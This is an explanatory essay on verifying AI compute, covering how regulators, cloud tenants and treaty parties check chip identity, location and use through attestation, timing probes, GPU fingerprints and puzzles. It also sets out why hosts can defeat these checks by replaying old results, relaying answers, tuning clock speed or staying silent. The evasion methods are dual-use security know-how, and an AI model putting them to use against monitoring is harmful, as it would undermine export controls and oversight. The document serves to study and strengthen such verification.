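# What software checks cannot certify about a machine whose operator holds the power switch

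## Who verifies whom, and what is being certified?

Compute certification is the practice of checking claims about a computer that somebody else controls. The computers are mostly those that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and the claims concern which chips a machine contains, where it is and what it has been doing. The verifier wants to know something about a machine that the host operates and physically controls. The verifier ends up with a certificate, which is a record of test results and the claims those results should support.

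Much of the evidence in a certificate comes from the machine itself, and the host can cut it off at any time, for example by unplugging the machine.

In a hypothetical example, a data-centre operator in Malaysia owns a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips and rents it to a customer abroad, who pays for H200s. A regulator licensed the export of the chips on condition that they stay in that building. The operator also declares that the server only answers queries for a chatbot, which would matter to foreign governments if a treaty limited the training of large AI models. The operator is the host, and the customer, the regulator and the foreign governments are verifiers.

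### Why anyone wants a certificate

A cloud customer mostly wants what it pays for. The provider tells it the chip model, region and price, but the customer cannot inspect the hardware. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a certificate for this situation. The tenant has to decide whether the chip is the advertised one, whether the job has since moved to another chip, and whether the machine is in the jurisdiction named in the contract. The suspect is the provider or a reseller. The tenant has an advantage over other verifiers because it rents the machine and can run its own programs on it.

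An export authority has no such access, and its concern is where the chips go. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes US export controls, has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the rules depend on somebody being able to check the end user after the sale and notice diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

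Paper checks and inventories may not be enough. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an indictment over $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers that a company in Southeast Asia ordered in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went on to China, and the FBI accuses the defendants of staging bogus equipment to pass audit inventories. If that is true, auditors counted fake equipment as real, so a test that only a working chip of the right kind can pass looks attractive. Later the same month, a US House committee passed a bill that would require location checks on advanced chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

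Treaty parties would ask for more, since they care about what the chips do. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. They consider three goals: locating AI chips, establishing that known chips are not being used in a large training run, and ensuring that a safety evaluation examines the intended model. The cheater they have in mind is a well-resourced state, a much harder opponent than a reseller who passes off a cheaper card.

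### The machine and the computer in front of it

The chips at issue are graphics processors, or GPUs. They were first built to draw images and now do most of the arithmetic in AI, because they can carry out a great many simple calculations at once. They do this work in units called streaming multiprocessors. An H200 has 132 of them, and a B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, has 148. High-bandwidth memory, a large, fast store beside the processor, holds a model's numbers while the chip works on them. Several smaller, faster stores sit between this memory and the processor.

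How long a multiprocessor waits for data depends on where the data is stored. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) reports that on the Nvidia A100, reading a value takes about 4 clock cycles from a register, the closest store, and about 30 from the next closest. Many of the tests in this field measure these delays, which are hard to fake at full speed even though nobody designed them as a security feature.

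A GPU receives messages through a host computer, which has its own ordinary processor, memory, operating system and drivers. A signal crosses the connection between them in roughly 500 nanoseconds. The driver puts commands into queues, the GPU reads them from there, and a copying engine moves data between the two memories. Whoever administers the host therefore stands between the verifier and the GPU. Ivanov and colleagues assume a hostile administrator who can read and alter the code and data of ordinary programs on the host, change commands on their way to the GPU, and insert messages on the connection.

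In Malaysia that administrator is the operator. The customer may have an account on the server, but the account exists on the operator's terms.

### Where the evidence comes from

At the factory, the chipmaker places a secret key in the chip, which the chip later uses to sign statements about its identity or state that outsiders can check. This is called attestation. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk by Aarne, describes two forms already in use. Platform attestation shows that a device is, for example, a real Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. Confidential computing builds on that to seal off a protected area inside the GPU and show which code is running there.

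Signed reports can also provide evidence of a chip's location. In the scheme that Erich Grunewald outlines in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a server at a known position, called a landmark, sends the chip a signal. The chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the delay shows the maximum distance between them. Nvidia has moved in this direction with location software that was optional when TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, citing The Register, reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States must run its Fleet Intelligence service. The service collects power draw, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs them with a certificate that Nvidia installs during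 manufacture, and sends them to Nvidia's servers.

All of this depends on the key, so the key and the hardware around it are the root of trust, the component that the verifier has to assume is uncompromised. Scher and Thiergart call protecting the key the main security problem, because anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel take this danger seriously enough to drop keys altogether and identify each GPU by a fingerprint, a pattern of small physical differences between chips.

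Software probes need no built-in key. A probe is a program or network measurement whose result should reveal some property of the machine. Older probes time the machine's response to an unpredictable challenge. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) traces the idea to SWATT and Pioneer, in which a loop reads the machine's memory in a pseudo-random order while the verifier times it. Ivanov and colleagues brought the method to GPUs. Their verifier sends a fresh challenge, and a program on the GPU computes a checksum over its own code, starting from that challenge. If someone has altered the program, the checksum should be wrong or late.

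*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) uses other puzzles: searches that keep thousands of threads busy, chains of calculation that nobody can speed up by splitting them, and large matrix multiplications of the kind AI chips normally run. In each case the verifier assumes that there is no way to get the right answer with less work. Even the software-only method in *SAGE* also depends on trusted hardware, because its verifier runs inside a protected area of an Intel processor on the same server.

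Verifiers can also observe the machine from outside, using inspectors, cameras, power meters or satellites. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the supply of a single H200 and compared its readings with recordings of permitted work. The host computer plays no part in producing such a signal. But the verifier must own the instrument, and Kimpson assumes that the operator cannot touch it. In Malaysia, that would mean getting a device into the operator's building and keeping it safe there.

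Of these sources, software probes are the ones a verifier can most often use today. Alpay and Alpay point out that many rented GPUs, especially consumer and workstation cards, give the tenant no signed report, but a probe can run on the chip as it is. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters for counting computations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to reach enough chips. Existing GPU counters are poor substitutes because a privileged host can reset or forge them, according to Monfared and colleagues. Being more widely available doesn't make probes stronger evidence, and Alpay and Alpay rank vendor attestation above their own method wherever the hardware offers it.

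### What a certificate may claim

"This server is compliant" is too vague to test. Certificates and proposals for them deal in six narrower claims.

| Claim | What it means for the server in Malaysia |
|---|---|
| Same device | These are the eight chips that the verifier measured at enrolment, the first measurement |
| Device class | They are H200s and not a cheaper model |
| Place | They are in the licensed building, or at least in the right country |
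| Correct execution | A program that the verifier sent ran unaltered and returned its true result |
| Amount of use | The chips did a stated quantity of work in a stated period |
| Absence of other activity | The chips did nothing besides the declared chatbot work |

Evidence for one claim often has no bearing on the next. A group called UnemploymentLabs found statistical traces in the published weights of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4, that match initialisation on Blackwell chips. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* explains the method. The traces are evidence of device class, but the researchers caution that they do not reveal where the chips were or how anyone got access to them, which is what an export authority would most like to know.

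Certifying a GPU's amount of use can mean certifying a minimum or a maximum. Monfared and colleagues set a minimum rate of work, λ_min, and accept that the GPU reached it if the average time per round of puzzles is no more than 1/λ_min. A treaty would usually set a maximum instead. A minimum for one kind of work implies a maximum for the rest only if the verifier also knows the machine's full capacity and how much of it the puzzles used.

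Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets others check the entries, and then argues that too few chip-hours remain unverified for a violation. Eight chips provide 5,760 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm 5,000 of them, a hidden training job could have used the other 760.

Absence is the hardest claim on the list, because it covers every moment and every kind of work. Even a perfect certificate of absence would cover only the eight chips it names. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) separates the problem of keeping monitored facilities honest from that of finding hidden ones, and cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that suggest how large the second problem is. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owning company,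 and the facilities it had identified housed only 15% of the total.

### What the host can do

Alpay and Alpay list three acts that their certificate cannot prevent. The host can cut the power, refuse to run the probe, or block the machine from the network services that the location test depends on. None of these takes any skill. From a distance, each can look the same as a broken cable, because an expected answer does not arrive in time. Such a missing answer is called silence, whatever its cause.

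Their guarantee is worded for "cooperative hosts", even though the adversary in their paper is the provider. This is consistent if a cooperative host is merely one that leaves the power on, runs the probe as the verifier sent it, and lets the network measurements through. Such a host may still be lying about its chips, and the probe may catch it. A hostile host may tamper with the answers or send none. *SAGE* assumes an adversary with an administrator's powers over the host computer and physical access to the hardware, but excludes attacks on the chips themselves and on the protected area where the verifier runs. Ivanov and colleagues still leave refusal out of scope, reasoning that an adversary this powerful can always keep a task from reaching the GPU.

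Classifiers that work well in cooperative settings can perform much worse in hostile ones. Ansari reports classifiers that recognise AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud environments, but adds that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate disguise. By November 2026, Kimpson could cite such tests, including one by Rahman and Tajdari. In that test, a classifier using the GPU's own telemetry reached 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU, but it caught only 43% of cases of one previously unseen, disguised form of fine-tuning.

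## What does a passed software probe show?

A machine passes a probe when it returns the right answer, usually within a time limit. The verifier then has to consider whether the answer came from a different chip, from the right chip running a different program, or from a file the host saved earlier.

### A map of delays

Alpay and Alpay's probe measures how long each multiprocessor on a GPU waits for data from different parts of memory. It puts one group of threads on every multiprocessor and runs the groups one at a time so that they don't slow each other down. In each turn, a single thread makes a series of reads. Every read supplies the address of the next, so the chip can't start a read early and distort the timing. The reads also skip the private cache beside each multiprocessor, because a value found there would not have to cross the chip. The probe produces a table of delays, L(s,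 r), with a row for each multiprocessor s and a column for each memory region r.

A second program boils the raw timings down to a summary S of counts, averages, variances and extreme values. It then applies SHA-256, a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Nobody knows how to find two files with the same string. The certificate C joins several of these strings end to end:

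C = H(source) ‖ H(config) ‖ H(S) ‖ H(R_archive) ‖ M

H is the hash function, "source" is the code of the probe, "config" is its settings, and R_archive is the stored raw data. M records the decision rule and some details of the device. The verifier, which doesn't need a GPU, receives C and S, recomputes the hashes of the summary, code and settings, and compares them with those in C. Then it applies the decision rule to S, for instance by comparing the map with the one from enrolment.

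Matching hashes mean nobody has changed the summary, code or settings since someone made the certificate. They don't show that the code ever ran. Anyone with the source code can hash it without running it and hash an invented summary alongside it. Alpay and Alpay claim only that the certificate proves "consistency of the measured evidence". The tenant, who starts the probe and collects the output, has to supply the link to a real chip. But if the host controls the underlying operating system, the tenant sees only the output that the host lets through.

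The measurement is very steady. In June 2026 Alpay and Alpay kept a rented RTX 5090, a consumer Blackwell card, at full load for six hours and mapped its delays about once a minute, for a total of 358 maps. The median jitter, meaning the typical variation over time in one multiprocessor's delay, was 0.09 clock cycles, or about 0.025% of the average delay. The average delay over the whole chip drifted by 0.029 cycles. Every later map correlated with the first at more than 0.9997.

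### Which model is it?

Alpay and Alpay use a variant of the probe to recognise a chip's model. It spreads 64 targets over a buffer that fills most of the GPU's memory, and its reads bypass the caches, so each delay depends on where the data physically sits. The analysis then treats the table of delays as a network of weighted links and uses the Fiedler vector, a standard tool from graph theory, to split the multiprocessors into two groups. If the memory system has two halves, each group should reach one half quickly and the other slowly.

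| GPU | Multiprocessors | Split found | Correlation between the groups | Extra delay across the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | None | 0.00 | None |
| H200 | 132 | 66 and 66 | −0.95 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | 74 and 74 | −0.76 | 30 cycles |

A strongly negative correlation means the regions that are slow for one group are fast for the other. The V100, the oldest of the three, has an undivided cache and no such pattern. The H200's cache has two partitions. The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon in one package. A read within one piece takes 278 cycles and a read across the join takes 308, so the crossing adds 30 cycles, or 15.5 nanoseconds. That is more than 300 times the jitter, although the jitter figure comes from the RTX 5090, not the B200.

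A host that rents out a V100 as an H200 would therefore fail, if it reports the real timings. But the evidence comes from only one chip of each model, across three generations, so we don't know how much one H200 differs from another, or whether the probe can distinguish an H200 from other Hopper chips. The customer in Malaysia has more reason to worry about a swap within the Hopper generation, because a close relative of the H200 would be much harder to notice in daily use than a V100.

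### Is it the same chip?

A fingerprint has to stay the same on one chip and differ between chips. The six-hour run gives limited support for the first requirement, because the card stayed warm throughout, at a median of 62 °C, and worked through a single session. The run didn't test whether the fingerprint would stay the same for a verifier who comes back after a month, a new driver and several restarts.

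Alpay and Alpay compared only two cards, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, which is a workstation card. They took one profile of delays from each multiprocessor, 170 from the first card and 188 from the second, and rescaled the profiles so that only their shape remained. A program then assigned each profile to the card that produced the most similar of the other 357, and all 358 assignments were correct.

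The perfect score comes from comparing two different products, which a verifier could tell apart by counting multiprocessors. Each multiprocessor contributed one profile, so the best match was always another multiprocessor on the same card. The score shows, as expected, that the parts of one card resemble each other more than they resemble the parts of a card with another design. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the comparison can't establish a difference between two chips of the same model, and refer to earlier work on GPU side channels for that.

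*DRAWNAPART* (2022) describes a method that looks for such differences directly. It gives a slow task to a few chosen execution units, the small processors inside a GPU, and a trivial task to the rest. The whole job takes as long as its slowest unit, so the total time shows how fast the chosen units are. Repeating this for different units gives a pattern that depends on tiny manufacturing differences.

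In each round of Tee and Happel's program, one thread on every multiprocessor races the others to add 1 to a shared counter and gets back the number it found there. These numbers show the order in which the threads arrived, which varies from chip to chip. The program runs many rounds, and a starting value called a seed sets the details of the race. Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times per seed on each, using two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each.

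Eight of every ten runs served as the enrolment and the other two as later checks. Each new fingerprint was matched to the stored one with the smallest sum of differences from it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

This is the same-model evidence that the topology certificate lacks, and it comes from the chip in the Malaysian example. But the test was easier than the one a verifier would face. Every chip that Tee and Happel checked was one of the 24 they had enrolled, so the program only had to choose among known candidates. A verifier who suspects a swap must also recognise a chip it has never seen. That requires a cut-off beyond which a fingerprint counts as foreign, but Tee and Happel report that two runs on the same chip occasionally differ a lot. They propose enrolling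 chips before sale, but they have not established that the fingerprint survives transport, a restart or a change of temperature, all of which a chip would undergo on its way to Malaysia.

### Is the answer new?

The formula for C contains no fresh value chosen by the verifier. Suppose the operator in Malaysia runs the probe honestly in January and sells the H200s in February. In March the regulator asks for a certificate. The operator takes January's summary, changes the date in the metadata, recomputes the hashes and sends the result. Every hash matches, and the map fits the enrolment as well as it did in January.

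Alpay and Alpay list replayed evidence from another machine among the attacks they consider. The location part of their certificate includes a creation time, but whoever makes the certificate also writes that time. A tenant is in a better position than the regulator, because it starts the probe itself and knows when. Even then, a host that controls the software underneath could stop the probe and return stored timings with a little random noise added.

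The usual defence against replayed answers is a nonce, a random value that the verifier picks at the time of the check and that the machine must incorporate into its answer. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020), a review of methods for checking remote devices, describes the attack that is possible without one. An attacker asks a clean device to attest to its state, keeps the answer, infects the device, and forwards the old answer when the verifier's request arrives.

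Adding a nonce to the formula for C would not be enough, because the operator could hash the new nonce together with the old timings. The nonce has to change the work that the chip does, so that an old result is wrong. This is awkward for a map of delays, which is useful as a fingerprint because it hardly changes. If the verifier asked for a random selection of memory regions, the operator could look up the answers in a stored map. A relay, meaning another machine that replies in place of the one under test, could also answer from a saved copy of the map. This is a problem for Alpay and Alpay's argument that a relay can't reproduce the enrolled chip's map.

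Tee and Happel use a fresh seed for each race to determine which thread takes part on each multiprocessor and how long it waits before it tries to access the counter. In a further test on 8 GPUs with 16 seeds, the fingerprints differed clearly from seed to seed. The host therefore can't reuse a stored answer to one seed for the next, but it could collect answers beforehand if it could guess which seeds were coming.

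The verifier can only use seeds for which it has enrolled the chip. A check every day for five years would take about 1,800 seeds. With eight enrolment runs per seed, as in the experiment, each chip would need almost 12 hours of enrolment before it could leave the factory. The method also assumes that nobody can predict or simulate a chip's answer without having the chip. The host can try to learn how by running as many races as it likes on its own hardware and fitting a model to the results. Tee and Happel say that establishing security would probably take several rounds of attack and repair. They suggest keeping many different fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that a host that has broken the known ones could still be caught by a new one.

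A nonce limits how old an answer can be, but it doesn't stop the host from swapping the chip or the software between challenges.

### Did the program run as the verifier sent it?

Ivanov and colleagues released SAGE, their self-checksum for GPUs, as a preprint in 2022 and presented it at a conference in 2023. *Pioneer*, by Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, had already used such a checksum on ordinary processors to detect rootkits, malware that hides inside the operating system.

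The verifier copies the checksum program into the GPU's memory and sends a separate random challenge for each multiprocessor. Each thread fills its registers with values derived from the challenge. It then repeatedly reads a pseudo-randomly chosen piece of the program's own code and mixes it into a running total. The GPU adds up the totals from all the threads and returns one number. The verifier computes the same number independently and checks both the value and the time it took to arrive.

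If both are right, the verifier and the GPU agree on a secret key. The checksum program then hashes the code the user wants to run, so that the verifier can compare it with the original. The checksum program starts that code directly, so no other program can run in between.

Timing matters because an attacker can alter the code and still produce the right checksum by keeping a clean copy of the original in memory and redirecting every read of an altered part to it. Each redirection takes extra instructions, so Ivanov and colleagues designed the checksum to leave the GPU no idle time in which to hide them. A read from main GPU memory takes 250 to 500 cycles, and the threads fill the wait with arithmetic that also feeds into the result. The best version reached 99% of the theoretical peak performance of an Nvidia A100.

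On that version an honest run took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. Ivanov and colleagues put the cut-off 2.5 standard deviations above the average:

0.4941 + 2.5 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.4964 seconds

They estimate that an honest run exceeds this cut-off about 0.5% of the time, in which case the verifier starts again. To simulate an attack, they inserted one instruction that does nothing into the 428-instruction loop, which ran 100,000 times. The average time rose to 0.4977 seconds. The minimum they report is 0.4966 seconds, still over the cut-off, so the verifier detected the change.

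The margin between 0.4966 and 0.4964 is about a quarter of a millisecond. SAGE's verifier can measure a difference this small because it runs in an enclave, a protected area of the Intel processor, on the same server as the GPU. Over the internet, ordinary variation in network delay would hide the difference, so the regulator would be trusting an enclave in the operator's building to time the GPU.

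The verifier must also know the GPU's exact model and clock speed in advance, so SAGE assumes the device class and can't establish it. If run time is inversely proportional to clock speed, a host could bring the average altered run under the cut-off by raising the clock speed by only 0.3%.

In the 2023 conference version, Ivanov and colleagues deal with this by aiming to protect only against remote attackers who can change software, whereas the preprint allowed for physical access. They assume that the machine's owner or a trusted cloud provider looks after the hardware. That assumption suits a company whose server has been hacked, but not the Malaysian case, where the owner is the suspect.

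The cut-off also comes from a version without one of SAGE's defences. An attacker can leave an intact copy of the checksum program in memory for the checksum to read, and run an altered copy from somewhere else. To prevent this, Ivanov and colleagues added instructions that the program rewrites as it runs, depending on the current total. With this defence the GPU reached only 75% of its peak, which leaves spare capacity for an attacker to use, and the preprint contains no one-instruction test for that version. An extra inner loop brought the GPU back to 100%, but the Intel processor then needed 2,337 seconds (almost 39 minutes) to check a 12.4-second run. Ivanov and colleagues considered that too slow to be practical. They attribute the problem to the hardware's lack of a quick way to clear the instruction cache, which they think a GPU maker could fix.

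*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* criticises SWATT and Pioneer as largely heuristic because they have no formal bound on how much work an attacker can hide. SAGE also relies on an engineering argument that its checksum can't run faster because the code already reaches the GPU's peak performance, but Nvidia publishes little about how its chips execute instructions.

Subject to all this, a pass supports the fairly strong claim that the program the verifier approved ran once without being altered. The user has to repeat the whole procedure before running another program. Since every A100 should compute the same checksum in about the same time, the result doesn't identify the individual chip.

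### Was the chip free?

Monfared and colleagues want to know whether a GPU is busy with work that the host hasn't declared. In the hardest case, they assume that neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy. They give the GPU a demanding task and see whether other work interferes with it. The tasks are their three kinds of puzzle and a memory test.

- In the hash search, the GPU looks for an input whose hash falls below a target. A lower target means more work, and the chosen hash function also needs a lot of memory.
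- The delay chain is a long series of squarings of very large numbers. The GPU runs hundreds of chains side by side.
- The matrix puzzle uses tensor cores, the parts of the chip that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. In the tests the matrices had 32,768 rows and columns.
- The memory-residency test checks whether a large block of data is still in the GPU's own memory.

The verifier needs to check the answers with little computation. For a hash search, it hashes the proposed input once. For a matrix product, it can use Freivalds' algorithm, which multiplies both the claimed product and the original matrices by a random vector and compares the results. For matrices with n rows, this takes on the order of n² steps, compared with n³ for ordinary multiplication. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product passes one round with probability at most one half. Monfared and colleagues use five rounds,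 so a wrong product would pass all of them with probability at most 1 in 32.

The timings responded to other work. On an Nvidia T4, a small data-centre GPU, the hash search slowed down a little when a language model with a 2 GB footprint ran alongside it, and more with a 9 GB model. The delay chain responded to work on the general-purpose cores, and the matrix puzzle to work on the tensor cores. Solving times for the hash search and the matrix puzzle depend heavily on luck, so a single slow answer is weak evidence of other work and the verifier has to average over many rounds. The delay chain's timing varies much less.

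In the memory-residency test, the verifier has the GPU store a large block of random data, which the host can't compress. At a random moment within the next two minutes, the verifier sends fresh nonces, and the GPU must compute a hash that depends on them and on reads scattered across the block. If the host has moved the block to the server's ordinary memory to make room for a model, every read has to cross the slower connection between that memory and the GPU.

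Monfared and colleagues tried this 550 times on an H100 with a 60 GB block. The two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds, which is over a thousand times SAGE's margin and large enough to detect over a network. When they ran a 72-billion-parameter language model on the same GPU, it used so much memory that part of the block spilled into the server's memory, and the answers became visibly slower.

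The results are clear for the two situations compared, but Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds and give no rates for false alarms or missed violations. The competing work in their tests was ordinary language models that nobody was trying to hide. A pass also doesn't rule out activity outside the block. On an H100 with 80 GB of memory, a 60 GB block leaves 20 GB, which is enough for a small model. The verifier can make the block larger, but that leaves less memory for declared work, and a chatbot operator is unlikely to buy expensive memory just to hold random numbers.

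For the server in Malaysia, it matters more that Monfared and colleagues' test cannot distinguish between GPUs of the same model. The test relies on small rounding differences in a GPU's arithmetic, which vary between models but not between chips of one model. Monfared and colleagues accept that an identical GPU elsewhere could answer, because their assumptions permit it. In a server with eight H200s, an idle chip could then answer for a busy one. The verifier could challenge all eight at once so that none is idle, but the host might have a ninth. Combining the puzzles with a fingerprint of the individual chip, such as Tee and Happel's, might close this gap, but the fingerprint would have to come from the same computation as the puzzle's answer. Otherwise, the right chip could supply the fingerprint while another solved the puzzle.

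The three puzzles and the residency test also differ in how much time they cover. The puzzles can run continuously, but doing so uses extra power and noticeably slows the legitimate work. The residency test barely slows that work because it runs only when a challenge arrives. It covers the time between challenges only if the host doesn't know when the next one will come and can't put the data back quickly enough.

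| Probe | What a pass supports | For which moment | On which assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay map, identity | The map matches the enrolled one and doesn't come from a different product | Whenever someone measured the timings, which the certificate can't fix | The host returns real and new timings; chips of the same model have different maps |
| Delay map, class | The memory layout fits the claimed generation of chip | As above | The host returns real and new timings; the one chip tested is typical of its model |
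| Race fingerprint | The answer came from one particular enrolled chip | Between the arrival of the seed and the answer | Nobody can predict or simulate the chip; the fingerprint survives transport, restarts and temperature changes |
| Self-checksum | The checksum program and the code it started ran unaltered | The check and the one run after it | The enclave is honest; the verifier knows the GPU's model and clock speed; no faster method exists |
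| Timed puzzles | Suitable hardware did the work without much competition | While the puzzles ran | There is no shortcut; no other machine helped |
| Memory residency | The data block was in the fast memory of a GPU of the right model | When the challenge arrived, and probably shortly before | The host couldn't foresee the challenge; no identical GPU stood in |

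## Can any protocol force a host to answer?

The probes described so far all depend on the machine answering. No protocol can force it to, even one that demands a signed message every minute, and the reason isn't specific to GPUs.

### A dead server and a quiet one

The H200s in Malaysia have no direct connection to the regulator. Whatever they send goes through the server's driver, operating system and network card, and then through the building's switches. The operator controls all of these, so it can stop any message in either direction. Giving the chip its own radio would not prevent this, because an operator with physical access to the chip can put it in a metal box that blocks the signal.

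If the operator stops every message, the regulator sees exactly what it would see if the server had burnt out. The operator can also imitate a slower breakdown, for example by letting the server answer for three weeks, slow down over an afternoon and then stop.

A protocol specifies what the verifier sends and what it concludes from the replies and their timing. If two situations produce the same replies at the same times, the verifier must draw the same conclusion in both. A verifier that treats silence as refusal will therefore also accuse an operator whose power supply has failed, while one that treats silence as failure will excuse an operator who is secretly training a model. Having the verifier make random choices doesn't help, because each conclusion is then as likely in one situation as in the other. Stronger cryptography doesn't help either, because the operator can still discard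 signed messages.

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, in *The Fault Detection Problem*, use the same kind of argument for networks of machines that watch each other for departures from an agreed algorithm. They prove that certain faults are undetectable by constructing two runs, one with the fault and one without, that look identical to the honest machines. To detect the fault, those machines would have to accuse somebody in the first run and nobody in the second, but they have the same information in both.

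Haeberlen and Kuznetsov also distinguish between a machine that sends something it shouldn't (a commission fault) and one that fails to send something it should (an omission fault). A commission fault leaves signed messages that anyone can check, but an omission has no "self-contained proof", because the missing message may still arrive. If there are known limits on how long messages and processing can take, the honest machines can at least establish that an answer is overdue. This doesn't show why the answer is missing, since a crashed machine and one set up not to answer commit the same omission. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov assume that the network eventually delivers every message. The regulator's network doesn't guarantee that, so the cause might even be a broken cable that the operator never touched.

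The lack of proof matters most when several verifiers have to act together. The operator could answer some of the foreign governments in the example and ignore the rest. A government that holds two contradictory signed reports can forward them to the others, but one that received nothing has only its own claim to offer. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov calculated how many messages fault detection takes when there is no limit on delivery time. With ten machines, up to five of them faulty, the honest ones may have to send 7 messages for every message in the original protocol to expose commission faults. For omission faults they may have to send 19, or 81 if all honest machines must agree on whom to suspect.

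### Safety and liveness

In computer science, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. For a certificate, safety means that the verifier never accepts a false claim, and liveness means that it eventually receives an answer.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, σ, and a property P as the set of runs that satisfy it. If σ_i stands for the first i states of the run, P is a safety property when

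σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σ_i β ∉ P for every continuation β

In other words, a violation happens at a definite point, and nothing that follows can repair it. P is a liveness property when

for every finite beginning α, there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P

However long the regulator has waited, the host could still answer tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider give guaranteed service, where every request eventually gets a response, as an example of liveness.

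The verifier can preserve safety because it decides what to accept and can reject any doubtful response. Liveness requires the host to act. A good probe can therefore make a pass informative, but it can't guarantee that the host will return a result.

Setting a deadline doesn't force the host to answer, but it makes the requirement a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition. If the server must answer within ten seconds, no later event can make up for a missed deadline. The host can still violate the requirement at any time, but the verifier can stop waiting after ten seconds and record that no answer came.

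Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects everything never accepts a false claim. A useful probe must also let an honest machine pass if its host cooperates, which is the condition in Alpay and Alpay's guarantee.

### What the theorems about crashes prove

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson consider a group of processes, which are running programs that exchange messages. Each process starts with a 0 or a 1, and they all have to agree on one of the two. The paper proves that no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one process may stop without warning.

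The proof first shows that some starting position leaves both outcomes open, and then that from any open position the messages can arrive in an order that leads to another open position. The processes can therefore continue forever without deciding. In the run that Fischer and colleagues construct, every message arrives and no process crashes. The possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision, because the other processes can never safely stop waiting for a slow one.

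This theorem doesn't prove that a host can withhold its answers, because the regulator has a clock and isn't trying to reach an agreement with the server. Fischer and colleagues assume that processes have no synchronised clocks and that messages can take any length of time, so one process can't tell whether another has died or is just very slow. This well-known difficulty follows directly from their assumptions and isn't the result they prove. They also assume that the network delivers every message and that nobody is malicious, conditions much more favourable than those in Malaysia. The simpler argument about who controls the wiring holds even with perfect clocks. Fischer and colleagues caution that their result doesn't make such problems unsolvable in practice, and they call for models with more realistic assumptions about timing.

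Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), supplied one such model. They give each process a failure detector, a component that lists the processes it suspects of having crashed and may be wrong. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every crashed process, and accuracy limits its false suspicions. Even a detector that never stops making mistakes can be good enough for agreement, as long as a majority of the processes keep working. If the detector performs worse than the protocol assumes, the processes may never decide (a loss of liveness), but they won't decide on different values (safety is preserved). A certificate should likewise be designed so that a wrong suspicion may delay it but can't make it false.

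Verifiers should be careful about copying the timer that Chandra and Toueg describe as an example. Every process regularly sends a message to show that it is alive. If the message is late, the others suspect the sender, and if it then arrives, they stop suspecting it and allow more time in future. This suits honest machines that are sometimes slow, but a dishonest operator could repeatedly answer slightly late until the verifier allowed a very long delay. That would ruin a timed probe such as SAGE's checksum, because a cheating machine needs extra time to produce the right answer.

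A server can also appear to be running normally while withholding the answer a check needs. Doudou, Garbinato and colleagues (1999) study muteness failures, in which a malicious process stops sending the messages that an algorithm needs but may go on sending "I am alive". In Malaysia the server might respond to simple network requests and serve its chatbot all day while the probe never returns. Doudou and colleagues' muteness detector, which works under certain timing assumptions, lets the other processes notice the missing messages and continue without the mute one. This does not help a regulator who needs an answer from that particular server.

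### At least this much

A host that can withhold an answer can also give a weaker answer than its machine allows. Suppose a server can complete at most K puzzles per second, and the verifier sees it complete w puzzles in t seconds. Then

K ≥ w/t

and that is all the verifier learns about K. Eight GPUs can answer as though they were four if the operator assigns the other four to something else. Every capacity from w/t upwards is consistent with the same answers.

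The minimum-rate test proposed by Monfared and colleagues also has this form. With a minimum of ten rounds per minute, rounds must average six seconds or less. An average of nine seconds fails the test, but it doesn't show that the GPU can't complete ten rounds per minute. The GPU may have been busy, or the operator may have held the answers back.

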